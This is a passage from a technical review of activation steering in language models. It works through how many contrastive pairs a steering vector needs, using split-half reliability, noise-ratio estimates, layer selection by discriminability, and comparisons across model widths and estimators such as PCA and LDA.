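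The cosine between the vectors from the two halves, s, understates how close the vector from all the pairs is to the true average, because each half has its own noise and only half the data. The vector from all the pairs has a cosine of about √(2s/(1 + s)) with the true average. The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its halves.

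| Cosine between halves of 20 | Cosine of the 40-pair vector | Estimated R | Pairs for 0.9 | Pairs for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 80 | 341 | 741 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 47 | 199 | 432 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 20 | 85 | 185 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 8.6 | 37 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 5 | 21 | 46 |

A pilot's estimate is less reliable when the noise occupies fewer directions. At h = 20 and a true value of s = 0.5, noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would move the measured cosine by only about 0.01. Noise confined to 35 dimensions would move it by about 0.11, and the estimated number of pairs needed for a cosine of 0.95 could then range from roughly 120 to 290. Averaging over many random divisions removes the variation due to how the pairs are divided, but not the variation due to which 40 pairs the developer wrote. Estimates are especially unreliable when s is low, because a small change in s then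 makes a large change in R. If s is below about 0.2, it is better to double the size of the pilot than to trust the estimate.

### Splitting by topic, wording or speaker

A random split fails when the pairs share a source. In the earlier example, 100 pairs use only five wordings, with R = 25 and a fifth of the noise due to wording. Both halves contain all five wordings, so they share the same wording error and agree at about 0.83. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimated cosine of 0.95 for the whole set, but the true value is 0.67.

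If the developer put two wordings in one half and three in the other, the halves would agree at about 0.29, which exposes the problem. Counting wordings instead of pairs, with h = 2.5, gives R ≈ 6 and the correct cosine of 0.67 for the five wordings together. The developer would need about 57 wordings to reach 0.95.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) used four pairs for each of 25 topics, each pair containing a pleased message and an annoyed one. They chose a layer using ten topics and measured agreement on the other fifteen, averaging over 100 random divisions of the fifteen into groups of seven and eight. Choosing the layer on separate topics matters because the layer that looks best out of many will look good partly by luck.

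Across four models, the halves agreed at 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba, with Hausa in between. With about 30 pairs per half, this implies that R is roughly 5 to 11 for English and 45 to 270 for Yoruba. Every model would need at least four times as many Yoruba pairs as English pairs for the same concept, even though its width and features are the same in both languages. The cause is unclear. The models probably saw less Yoruba in training, and different people wrote different topics, so splitting the pairs by topic may also split them by writer.

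Classification accuracy would not have shown this difference. On Yoruba, agreement between the halves was 0.10 in the smallest Gemma 4 model, but a classifier at the same layer labelled 62.5% of messages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier can succeed with any feature that separates the two classes, and that feature may vary between samples.

Comparing the halves can also test whether a vector is specific to its concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares emotion directions in a speech model, each built from half of ten speakers. The anger direction from one half agreed with the other half's anger and surprise directions at 0.65 and 0.60, respectively. This margin of 0.05 suggests that most of what the anger vector reliably captured was common to both emotions. For sadness, the margin over the most similar other emotion was 0.58. When directions for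 different emotions came from the same speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the shared voices.

Two noisy estimates of the same direction won't reach a cosine of 1, so *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the split-half cosine as a practical ceiling when comparing estimated vectors. If two datasets each have a split-half cosine of 0.5, the cosine between their full vectors should be only about 0.67, even when the true directions are identical.

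### Checking the formula at several sample sizes

If the formula is right, R should be the same whatever the size of the halves. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to check this for 1,036 concepts, each with an opposite. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. Each story about a concept was paired with one that started from the same premise but expressed the opposite. The activations came from Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and were averaged over the words of each story.

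The table gives the median agreement between vectors from separate samples, as a range over the three models. The researchers sampled the two sides independently for the first two rows and kept each story with its partner for the last two.

| Stories per side | Partners kept together | Agreement | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 0.39–0.47 | 9–13 |
| 128 | No | 0.91–0.93 | 10–13 |
| 250 | Yes | 0.988–0.990 | 2.5–3.0 |
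| 500 | Yes | 0.994–0.995 | 2.5–3.0 |

R barely changes when the sample grows sixteenfold, which is good evidence that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. A pilot of eight stories per side would have predicted the agreement at 128 almost exactly. These figures are medians, so an individual concept could behave differently.

Matching the texts in each pair cut R to about a quarter of its unmatched value, so a cosine of 0.95 would take about 25 pairs instead of about 100. Without matching, a Russian diary might be compared with a German news report, and the differences in language and genre would add to the noise.

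Directions for some concepts settled faster than others, in nearly the same order in all three models (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96). Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% in every model. Directions generally settled more slowly when the stories on the two sides used similar words. This fits the formula, since texts that differ less may produce a smaller gap D. Before running a model, a developer can therefore guess which concepts will need many pairs.

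Classification accuracy again stabilized with far fewer examples than the vector's direction did. With eight stories per side, a randomly chosen story about the concept scored above one about its opposite 81% to 93% of the time, but agreement between two vectors built from that many stories was below 0.5. High accuracy on held-out texts is therefore a poor reason to stop collecting pairs for steering.

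### Braun's convergence curves

Braun measured convergence at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat by drawing random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 trials at each size, and comparing each subset's vector with the vector from 500 pairs. As noted earlier, the cosine similarity on most of the 36 datasets was 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, so Braun used 250 pairs per vector in later experiments. In a second run with 10 to 100 pairs, vectors for the more steerable behaviours generally converged faster.

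Because the 500 pairs include the subset, the cosine is too high. With no concept in the data at all, a vector from 150 of the 500 pairs would still have a cosine of √(150/500) = 0.55 with the reference. Rearranging the earlier formula for this overlap gives R from a measured cosine m, where n is the size of the subset and N the size of the reference:

R = (1 − m²) / (m²/n − 1/N)

The next table shows how much the overlap matters for a vector from 150 pairs.

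| R | Against the 500 pairs that include it | Against 500 fresh pairs | Against the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| No concept | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The correction is small for good datasets and grows as quality falls, so an uncorrected curve is most misleading for bad datasets, when a developer most needs a warning.

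The lengths of the differences give a second estimate of R, without any splitting. A single pair difference has an average squared length of D² + T, while the vector from all n pairs has a squared length of D² + T/n. If Q is the first divided by the second, then

R = (Q − 1) / (1 − Q/n)

Braun found that single differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets, which gives R ≈ 3, and more than four times as long for the least steerable, which gives R above 15. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 therefore takes about 28 pairs for the most steerable datasets and over 140 for the least, even though the layer, model, embedding dimension and number of stored features are the same. Like a random split, this estimate treats the pairs as independent and does not detect repeated wordings.

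### Stable vectors from different prompt formats

Braun also built vectors from seven prompt formats, which used different combinations of a prefilled final answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. In the instruction format, the positive text told the model to answer as someone who, for example, loves music, and the negative text as someone who has no interest in it. The activation came from the last token of the prompt, before any answer.

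With only ten pairs, these instruction vectors had an average agreement of at least 0.96 on every dataset, which puts R below 1. When the pairs had filled-in answers and no instruction, the averages ranged from 0.19 to 0.91. On the worst dataset the standard deviation was 0.65, so some of the ten-pair vectors must have pointed in nearly opposite directions. A single dominant feature could cause this, but noise spread over thousands of dimensions could not. The feature is most likely the answer letter, because ten randomly chosen pairs are seldom split evenly between A and B.

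Yet the instruction vectors steered no better. Averaged over the datasets, vectors from every format shifted the model towards the desired answers, and none clearly beat the others. Depending on the format, the vectors shifted the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions. Braun tested all the vectors on prompts in the original multiple-choice format, which may have favoured the vectors built from that format over the instruction vectors.

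The vectors from different formats also pointed in different directions, with pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise explains little of this, since each vector came from 250 pairs. If a behaviour had one true direction, two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 could not both be close to it. At least one would have a cosine of 0.73 or less with it, however stable both were.

The instructions probably look stable because the same two precede every question in a dataset. Their wording adds the same vector to every difference, and a split-half test counts whatever repeats as signal. A developer who uses instructions should write several pairs and put different ones in different halves. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a related check that builds a separate vector from each of five prompt pairs and compares them. When some vectors differed from the rest, averaging only the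 largest group with mutual cosines above 0.7 gave a vector that won 67% of comparisons at the same layer and strength.

Changing who writes the texts has a milder effect. In the data from Scherbakov and colleagues, two language models each wrote half of the stories. The vectors from the two writers had a cosine of about 0.87, compared with the 0.99 expected from sampling noise alone. If both vectors deviate equally from a shared direction, each has a cosine of about 0.93 with that direction, and more stories from the same writer would not raise it.

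Sentence length produced the clearest case of a stable but wrong vector. In one model, Said and colleagues found a layer where the Yoruba sentiment halves agreed at 0.94, but the sentiment vector had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction built by contrasting long and short messages. They excluded any layer where this overlap reached 0.15. The same check works for any text feature a developer can measure.

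### When steering stops improving

Behaviour can level off before or after the direction does, depending on the method and the test. In *VSPO* (2026), which uses a steering vector during training, the expertise score rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then flattened. Hao and colleagues found a similar plateau at around 80 to 100 examples in Llama 3. At R = 20, 100 pairs give a cosine of 0.91 and 150 give 0.94, so more pairs could improve the direction only slightly.

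*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for its method, AUSteer. On Gemma 2 9B, AUSteer was about as accurate with 300 to 500 pairs as with 1,000. But it counts how often each coordinate of the activation is higher in the positive text than in the negative one, rather than averaging the differences into a vector. It then rescales at most 100 of the most consistent coordinates.

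The pairs are used to rank coordinates, so the number needed depends on how consistent a coordinate can look by chance. With 100,000 candidate coordinates and no real signal, the most consistent one would still favour one side in about 64% of 300 pairs, or 58% of 1,000. A coordinate that truly favours one side 80% of the time stands out with either number of pairs. The AUSteer figure is useful to someone choosing that method, but it is weak evidence of how many pairs a difference in means requires.

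Bas and Novak conclude from the experiment described earlier that about ten examples capture the direction, while stronger steering needs 100 or more. Their curve covers one of the study's 50 behaviours, a vegan persona. The formula supports the claim about stronger steering better than the claim about ten examples. At R = 20, a ten-pair vector has a cosine of only 0.58 with the true average, and it adds about three times as much noise as a 100-pair vector for the same amount of the concept. The ten-pair vector may still steer at low strength if the noise does not disrupt the model too much.

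### Why separation predicts steering in some studies

Braun uses the discriminability index, d′, to predict from the activations alone whether a vector will steer well, which could save developers work. The index is the distance between the average projections of the positive and negative activations onto the steering vector, divided by the typical spread within each group. A d′ of 3 means that the averages are three standard deviations apart. Across Braun's 36 datasets, a higher d′ correlated with stronger steering and fewer questions moved in the wrong direction.

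Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steering quality was −0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a strong correlation. However, the studies measured different things.

| | Bas and Novak | Braun | Bhattarai and Alhanai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Size of the difference | Distance divided by spread along the vector | Squared distance divided by total variance |
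| Steering result | Judge's score for the trait in steered text | Change in preference between two answers | Change in preference between two answers |
| Behaviours | 50, of five kinds | 36 multiple-choice datasets | 38 multiple-choice datasets |

The most important distinction is that Bas and Novak did not divide by the noise. A large difference can come with even larger noise, and then R is high and the vector is poor. Their description also leaves some doubt about which difference they measured, because one passage refers to activations and another to the judge's trait scores for the positive and negative examples. If they measured the length of the activation difference, their result agrees with Bhattarai and Alhanai's finding that squared length alone hardly predicted steerability on persona datasets in two Llama models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the model Bas and Novak used.

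The measures of steering differ as well. A judge's score for the final text partly reflects what the model would have written without steering, while a change in preference does not. Bas and Novak also included behaviours that depend on knowledge. Steering towards public figures such as Marie Curie scored 51 out of 100, compared with 89 for asking the same model to play the part. For personality traits, steering scored 91 and prompting 88. Texts by and not by Marie Curie may be easy to tell apart, but a vector cannot easily supply the facts of her life. Mixing the two kinds of behaviour would therefore weaken any link between separation and steering success.

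Measuring d′ on the same pairs used to build the vector makes the two groups look further apart than they are, because the vector points partly along those pairs' noise. With pure noise spread evenly over d dimensions, n pairs would still give a d′ of about √(2d/n), which is 5.2 for 300 pairs at a width of 4,096. Real noise is less evenly spread, so the inflation is usually smaller. Building the vector from half the pairs and measuring d′ on the other half avoids the problem.

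### Choosing the layer and testing the vector

The discriminability index (d′) is most useful for choosing a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Trying every combination of 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs, and on multiple-choice questions it achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved 97%. The method did worst on hallucination. In Gemma, the top three layers raised the rate of hallucinated answers from 32% to 76%, while the best layer raised it to 96%.

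The method also worked for open-ended text, using vectors built from 128 pairs of full answers, but its success depended on where the activations came from.

| Source of the activations | Highest layer | Top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The figures are again medians, and there were exceptions. For survival instinct in Llama, averaging over the answer and trying the top three layers gave a score of 0.50, compared with 0.76 at the best layer. R also depends on the layer, so a developer should choose the layer before using the split-half procedure to decide how many pairs to collect.

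Geometry was much less reliable for judging individual answers. Hundia and colleagues checked whether they could tell from a steered answer's position along the vector if steering had worked. On multiple-choice questions, they could tell almost perfectly for the three behaviours with a d′ of about 5 or more, but barely better than chance for the two with a d′ below 2.5. In open-ended text, the results were inconsistent. A developer therefore has to read or score the steered text itself.

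That test needs at least two sets of held-out prompts, one for choosing the steering strength and one for the final result. Hundia and colleagues used 50 prompts per set for multiple choice and 32 per set for open-ended text. With 50 prompts, a success rate near one half has a standard error of seven percentage points, so a gain of five points from doubling the number of pairs could easily be chance. A small test is more informative if both vectors are tried on the same prompts and compared by counting the prompts where only one succeeds.

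The test should also score the quality of the text. Hundia and colleagues rejected any strength at which four or more of the 32 answers were not fluent, because a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination. Bas and Novak found that, on average across all their trials, steering lowered coherence from about 88 to 49 out of 100, and relevance to the question from about 80 to 44.

Sometimes the text deteriorates at a steering strength where the concept is still weak. If the two halves of the set also agree poorly, more pairs are likely to help. If the halves already have a cosine of at least 0.9 with each other across different topics and wordings, the whole set has a cosine of at least 0.97 with its true average. The problem is then probably the kind of pairs, the layer or the behaviour itself, and more pairs of the same kind would not fix it.

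## Whether wider models need more or fewer pairs

No published study appears to measure the noise ratio R in models that differ only in width. The closest evidence compares small and large models from the same family, which also differ in depth and in how much knowledge they store. Most of these comparisons measure how strongly a vector steers or how much damage it does. Neither measure gives the number of pairs a concept needs, because a precise vector can steer weakly if the model makes little use of its direction, and an imprecise one can do no visible harm at low strength.

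In theory, a wider model might need proportionally more pairs, the same number, or fewer if the developer only wants to protect one unrelated concept.

### Sample size in Llama 3 and Gemma 2

Hao and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B (width 4,096) with Llama 3 70B (width 8,192). They built steering vectors from increasing numbers of pairs, following the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). For each number of pairs, they varied the steering strength and counted how often the model chose the answer that matched the target behaviour, averaging over behaviours such as honesty and extraversion. In both models, the results began to converge at around 100 pairs.

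Doubling the width made no apparent difference, but the test is coarse. If R doubled from 25 to 50, a vector from 100 pairs would have a cosine of 0.82 with the true average difference instead of 0.89, and reaching 0.89 would take 200 pairs. The numbers of pairs tested follow the Fibonacci sequence (89, 144, 233), so convergence would come only one or two steps later. Hao and colleagues give no numerical criterion for convergence, and a shift that small would be easy to miss. Their result makes a tenfold increase in the number of pairs needed unlikely but does not rule out a doubling.

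*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. The table shows how much steering with a difference in means raised this score.

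| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Gain with 12 pairs | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Gain with 72 pairs | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Share of the gain from 12 pairs | 12% | 60% |

The wider model got a larger share of its full benefit from the first 12 pairs, the opposite of what one would expect if noise grew with width. The percentages are rough because the 12-pair and 72-pair results come from different test prompts.

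The score also depends on more than the accuracy of the direction. However large R is, the formula gives a 12-pair vector at least 41% of the cosine of a 72-pair vector, so a share of 12% must have another cause. One possible cause is the steering strength, which Yang and colleagues chose using all 72 pairs and kept for the smaller samples. At that strength, the longer, noisier vectors from fewer pairs are more likely to make the text less fluent. The layer is another possible cause, because they steered both models at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one.

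The larger model did not always gain more from 12 pairs. With LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, the gain fell from 0.39 in the smaller model to 0.09 in the larger one.

The story experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues gives direct estimates of R, which ranged from 9 to 13 across three models when the stories were unmatched. The models were 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions wide. Even if R grew in proportion to width, it would differ by only 14% between these two widths, which is too little to detect among models from three different developers.

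### Damage to general knowledge

Hao and colleagues also measured how steering at a strength of 2 affected both models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table shows the average change relative to the unsteered model.

| Pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
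| 13 | +3.6% | −9.3% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 34 | +3.4% | −8.4% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

The first few rows look as if R had doubled. The larger model lost 31.6% with two pairs, close to the 30.7% the smaller model lost with one, and 9.0% with five pairs, close to the 8.9% the smaller model lost with two. These rows fit the prediction for a fixed amount of noise per coordinate quite well.

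Going from 5 to 89 pairs should shrink the noise in a vector to about a quarter of its original length, but in the rest of the table the larger model's loss stayed between 7.4% and 13.8% with no clear trend. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to cause this remaining loss, and collecting more pairs would probably not remove it.

A strength of 2 may be a bigger push in the larger model. The strength multiplies the vector, and the damage probably depends on the scaled vector's length relative to the activation it changes. Hao and colleagues do not report these lengths. If the relative push were 1.4 times as large in the 70B model, its vectors would need twice as many pairs to reduce the noise to the same relative length, even if R were the same. A bigger push could also explain the loss that remains at 89 pairs.

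However, another of their results suggests that the same strength has less effect in the larger model, at least for the target behaviour. On the multiple-choice questions, the target behaviour increased until the strength reached about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. The larger model's curve looked like the smaller model's stretched along the strength axis, with the same peak height.

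Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage better, which is hard to reconcile with the MMLU scores. They base this on answers to open-ended questions, which lost coherence much faster in the 8B model as steering strength increased. Llama 3 70B graded these answers, including its own. Coherence and knowledge are different abilities, though, since a model can write a coherent answer that is wrong.

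The MMLU comparison is weak evidence about width for other reasons too. It involves only two models, and the larger one has 80 layers instead of 32. Hao and colleagues used only 285 MMLU questions, so differences of a few points between rows could be chance. The safest reading is that steering a large model with a vector from one or two pairs is risky.

Results from the two Gemma models do not show which size steering harms more. With all 72 pairs and a strength chosen separately for each model, steering with a difference in means lowered fluency by 0.26 points in the 2B model and 0.14 in the 9B model, on a scale from 0 to 2. Relevance to the instruction fell by 0.27 in the 2B model and 0.38 in the 9B model.

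### How strongly vectors steer larger models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering became weaker as models grew. They built refusal vectors for the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. Each question contained a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and offered a refusal and a compliant answer. They added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose to refuse. To summarise the results, they fitted a curve:

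y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve has three adjustable numbers, and they fitted it to three models. A curve of this shape can pass exactly through any three points that fall at a slowing rate, so a close fit is no evidence that steering strength follows an exponential law.

On the curve, the effect peaks at about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. More than 90% of the decline therefore occurs between the 7B and 13B models, whose widths are 4,096 and 5,120. The effect barely changes between the 13B model and the 70B model, which has a width of 8,192. If width were the cause, one would expect the effect to keep falling over this much larger increase.

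Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models weaken the vector's effect because they do more computation after the point where it enters. This would be an effect of depth, not width. They appear to have tested only one strength in each direction, and they propose testing larger vectors next. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, Llama 3 70B reached the same peak effect as the 8B model, but at about three times the strength. The decline in Llama 2 might also disappear at a higher strength. More pairs would help only if imprecise vectors caused the decline, and Ali and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs.

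Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, also got better results from a smaller model. They compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on four undesirable behaviours, including toxicity and sycophancy. They built every vector from 128 pairs, using four methods, and tried ten strengths. The score combined steering success with the coherence and variety of the text. The smaller model scored significantly higher in eight of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the larger model in two. There was no clear difference in the other six.

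A shortage of pairs is unlikely to explain this. The two OLMo models have widths of 4,096 and 5,120, so R would be only 25% higher in the larger model even if it grew in proportion to width. With 128 pairs, an increase in R from 25 to 31 would lower the cosine from 0.91 to 0.90. Depth is again a more plausible cause. Deshpande and colleagues added a vector at every layer, and the larger model has 64 layers while the smaller has 32, so it received twice as many additions at the same strength.

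In Gemma 2, by contrast, steering had a larger effect in the larger model. At the strengths Yang and colleagues chose for each size, steering with a difference in means raised the grade for expressing the concept by 0.31 points in the 2B model and 0.46 in the 9B model.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that more concepts become steerable as models grow. The experiment covered five of EleutherAI's Pythia models and used 23 concepts that each have two possible one-word answers, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia.

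| Parameters | Width | Layers | Steerable concepts | Average rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 768 | 12 | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 24 | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 16 | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 32 | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 4,096 | 32 | 9 | 0.037 |

To count steerable concepts, Billa applied the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers and checked whether the correct answer was already the top-scoring word. A concept counted as steerable if this was true for more than 10% of the prompts at the best layer. Although this test involves no steering, Billa found that it closely tracks steering success, but also that it depends on whether the model knows the answer. The count may therefore rise simply because larger models know more about continents or animals.

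The last column measures actual steering and is less regular. Billa describes a 3.4-fold increase from the smallest model to the largest, but the 410-million-parameter model had the highest value. The two largest models both have 32 layers, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of width. The number of steerable concepts stayed at nine, while the average effect rose from 0.030 to 0.037.

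These results provide little evidence about sample size, because every model received the same examples. Each vector was a difference in means over about 88 prompts per answer, made by putting about 22 items into each of four templates. Since each item appears four times, the number of independent examples may be closer to 22 than to 88.

Differences between models can also be large for reasons unrelated to size. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two other kinds of vector, which carry a task such as translation from worked examples into a new prompt. Across 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the vectors' success varied widely, and many models did not improve at all. Contrastive vectors may be more consistent, but a trend across two or three models could easily be ordinary variation between them.

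### The number of directions activations use

A wider model would need more pairs if noise filled its extra dimensions. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how many directions activations vary along in 18 models, with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. The measure is the participation ratio:

(Σ τⱼ)² / Σ τⱼ²

where τⱼ is the variance along direction j. It is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

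Guda first removed the part of each activation that points towards the model's predicted next token, then split the rest into the directions along which prompts differed most, a second group of directions, and a remainder that covers thousands of dimensions. The table shows results for three families, with open-ended prompts used for the leading directions and short-answer questions for the remainder.

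| Model | Width | Leading directions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 9.3 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 10.7 | 36 |
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 9.3 | 34 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 5.9 | 33 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 14.3 | 46 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 12.8 | 43 |

Neither number grows with width. The highest value for the remainder, 65, came from one of the two narrowest models. The type of prompt mattered much more. The average for the leading directions was about 4 on the short-answer questions and about 14 on the open-ended prompts. Guda also cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which used a different measure and found about ten dimensions in OPT models with widths from 1,024 to 4,096.

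The short-answer set contains only 224 prompts, which limits how many directions any analysis could find. This limit does not explain the low participation ratios, because variation spread equally over 4,096 dimensions would still have given a ratio of about 212. The ratios are probably low partly because the prompts can't vary in many ways, since they are 14 questions, each in 16 versions that differ in features such as wording and format. The participation ratio also gives little weight to weak directions, even when there are many of them, and their number could still increase with width.

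This is evidence against the simplest reason to expect wider models to need more pairs, which is that every coordinate adds independent noise. It fits better with the idea that noise comes from the features that differ between texts, whatever the width. But it does not establish that R is constant, because the total variance could grow while the number of directions stays the same. Also, Guda measured variation between whole prompts, much of which would cancel within a matched pair.

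The result also weakens the one prediction that favoured wider models, which was that they affect unrelated concepts less because the same error is spread over more dimensions. If the noise occupies about 40 directions at any width, adding dimensions does not reduce the error on a concept that lies within those directions.

### An experiment that varies only width

The Pythia family would allow a fairly clean test without training any new models. The versions with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order. The experiment could run as follows:

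1. Write 400 matched pairs for each of 30 concepts, varying topics and wordings and balancing features such as length.
2. Run the same pairs through all four models and record the differences at the same layer in models of equal depth.
3. Drop any concept that one of the models cannot tell apart from its opposite on held-out texts, since a model that has not learned a concept will have a high R for that reason alone.
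4. Estimate R from split halves of 25, 50, 100 and 200 pairs, and check that it is the same at each size.
5. For each concept, divide R in the wider model by R in the narrower one.

The table gives the predictions for a doubling of width, assuming that the gap stays the same.

| Assumption | R | Error on one unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise per coordinate | Doubles | Unchanged |
| Fixed active features, noise in all dimensions | Unchanged | Falls by 29% |
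| Fixed active features, noise in a fixed set of directions | Unchanged | Unchanged within those directions |
| Less crowding means fewer pairs | Falls | Falls |

Thirty concepts should be enough to tell a doubling of R from no change. If the natural logarithm of the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.4 across concepts, its average would have a standard error of about 0.07. A doubling would give an average of 0.69, and the smaller step from 2,560 to 4,096 would give 0.47 if R grew in proportion to width. The experiment needs activations for 96,000 short texts, a modest amount of computation for models of this size.

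The main remaining confound is that wider models predict text better. They may therefore separate a concept from its opposite more clearly, which would increase the gap and lower R. EleutherAI saved copies of each model throughout training, so an experimenter could also compare the narrower model with an earlier copy of the wider one that predicts text equally well. If the difference in R disappeared, prediction ability would be a more likely cause than width.

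A difference in R between just two models could still be due to chance, because two training runs at the same width can produce different models. Training several small models at each width from different random starting points would show how much R varies for this reason.

If R rose with width, the participation ratio of the pair differences would help explain why. Independent noise in every coordinate would raise this ratio roughly in proportion to width, given enough pairs to measure it. More active features would raise it less if their directions overlapped or a few of them dominated.

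A separate test on the same vectors should measure steering strength and damage. The experimenter should scale the added vector to the same fraction of the typical activation's length in every model, rather than use the same multiplier. Adding a random vector of equal length would show how much damage comes from the vector's length alone. Repeating the test with vectors computed from 5, 20, 100 and 400 pairs would show whether the remaining damage shrinks as the direction becomes more precise. The comparison between Llama 3 8B and 70B could not establish this.

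## Getting a cleaner direction from the same pairs

A developer who cannot collect more pairs may still get a better vector by combining the activation differences differently, reading the activations at another token or layer, or using information about the model's features gathered from other texts. These methods differ greatly in the resources they require, and several need more data than they save.

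### Averages, principal components and medians

The best-known alternative to averaging is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the pair differences vary most. A developer wants the direction that the differences share, which can be completely different. In the earlier example with balanced answer letters, the differences average to the corrigibility part, c, but vary only along the letter part, l, so PCA returns l instead of c. In the ideal case where every difference is the same vector, nothing varies, so PCA cannot identify a direction.

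Some versions of PCA skip the usual step of subtracting the mean. The concept then contributes D² to the variation PCA measures, and PCA can find it if no noise direction has a larger variance. PCA would still pick out a letter effect instead if that effect were longer than the gap D.

Im and Li compared the estimators on seven behaviours in a 7B Llama chat model. Steering with the difference in means gave the target answers an average probability of 71%, compared with 53% for PCA of the differences and 56% for the weights of a linear classifier. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the PCA vectors had length 1 and a multiplier of at most 3, while the difference in means kept its natural length. Two versions of PCA also scored within half a point of each other on every behaviour, as they would if neither had affected the model's answers. A plot of the corrigibility activations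 is better evidence because it does not depend on vector length. It shows the positive and negative activations separating along the difference in means but not along the PCA directions.

If a few extreme pairs dominate the average, a median may help. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, includes a difference in medians, which uses the middle value of each coordinate in each class. If the noise follows a bell curve, a median needs about 57% more examples than a mean for the same precision. Taking each class's median separately also loses part of the benefit of matching, so with contrastive pairs it is better to take the median of the pair differences.

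### Correcting for noisy directions

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts the difference in means v for noise that is larger in some directions than in others:

w = S⁻¹v

Here S is the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how much the noise varies in each direction. Multiplying v by the inverse of S divides each component by the noise variance in that direction, which shrinks the noisy components relative to the others.

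Suppose the gap is 1 and the noise has a variance of 2 along each of ten directions and 0.005 along each of 1,000 others, so the noise ratio R is 25. The table gives the cosine with the true direction after 100 pairs, assuming the developer knows S exactly. In the last column, the concept's strength also varies from pair to pair, with a variance of 2.

| Estimator | Concept direction is quiet | Concept direction is noisy |
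|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| LDA | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| LDA with 1 added to every variance | 0.97 | 0.78 |

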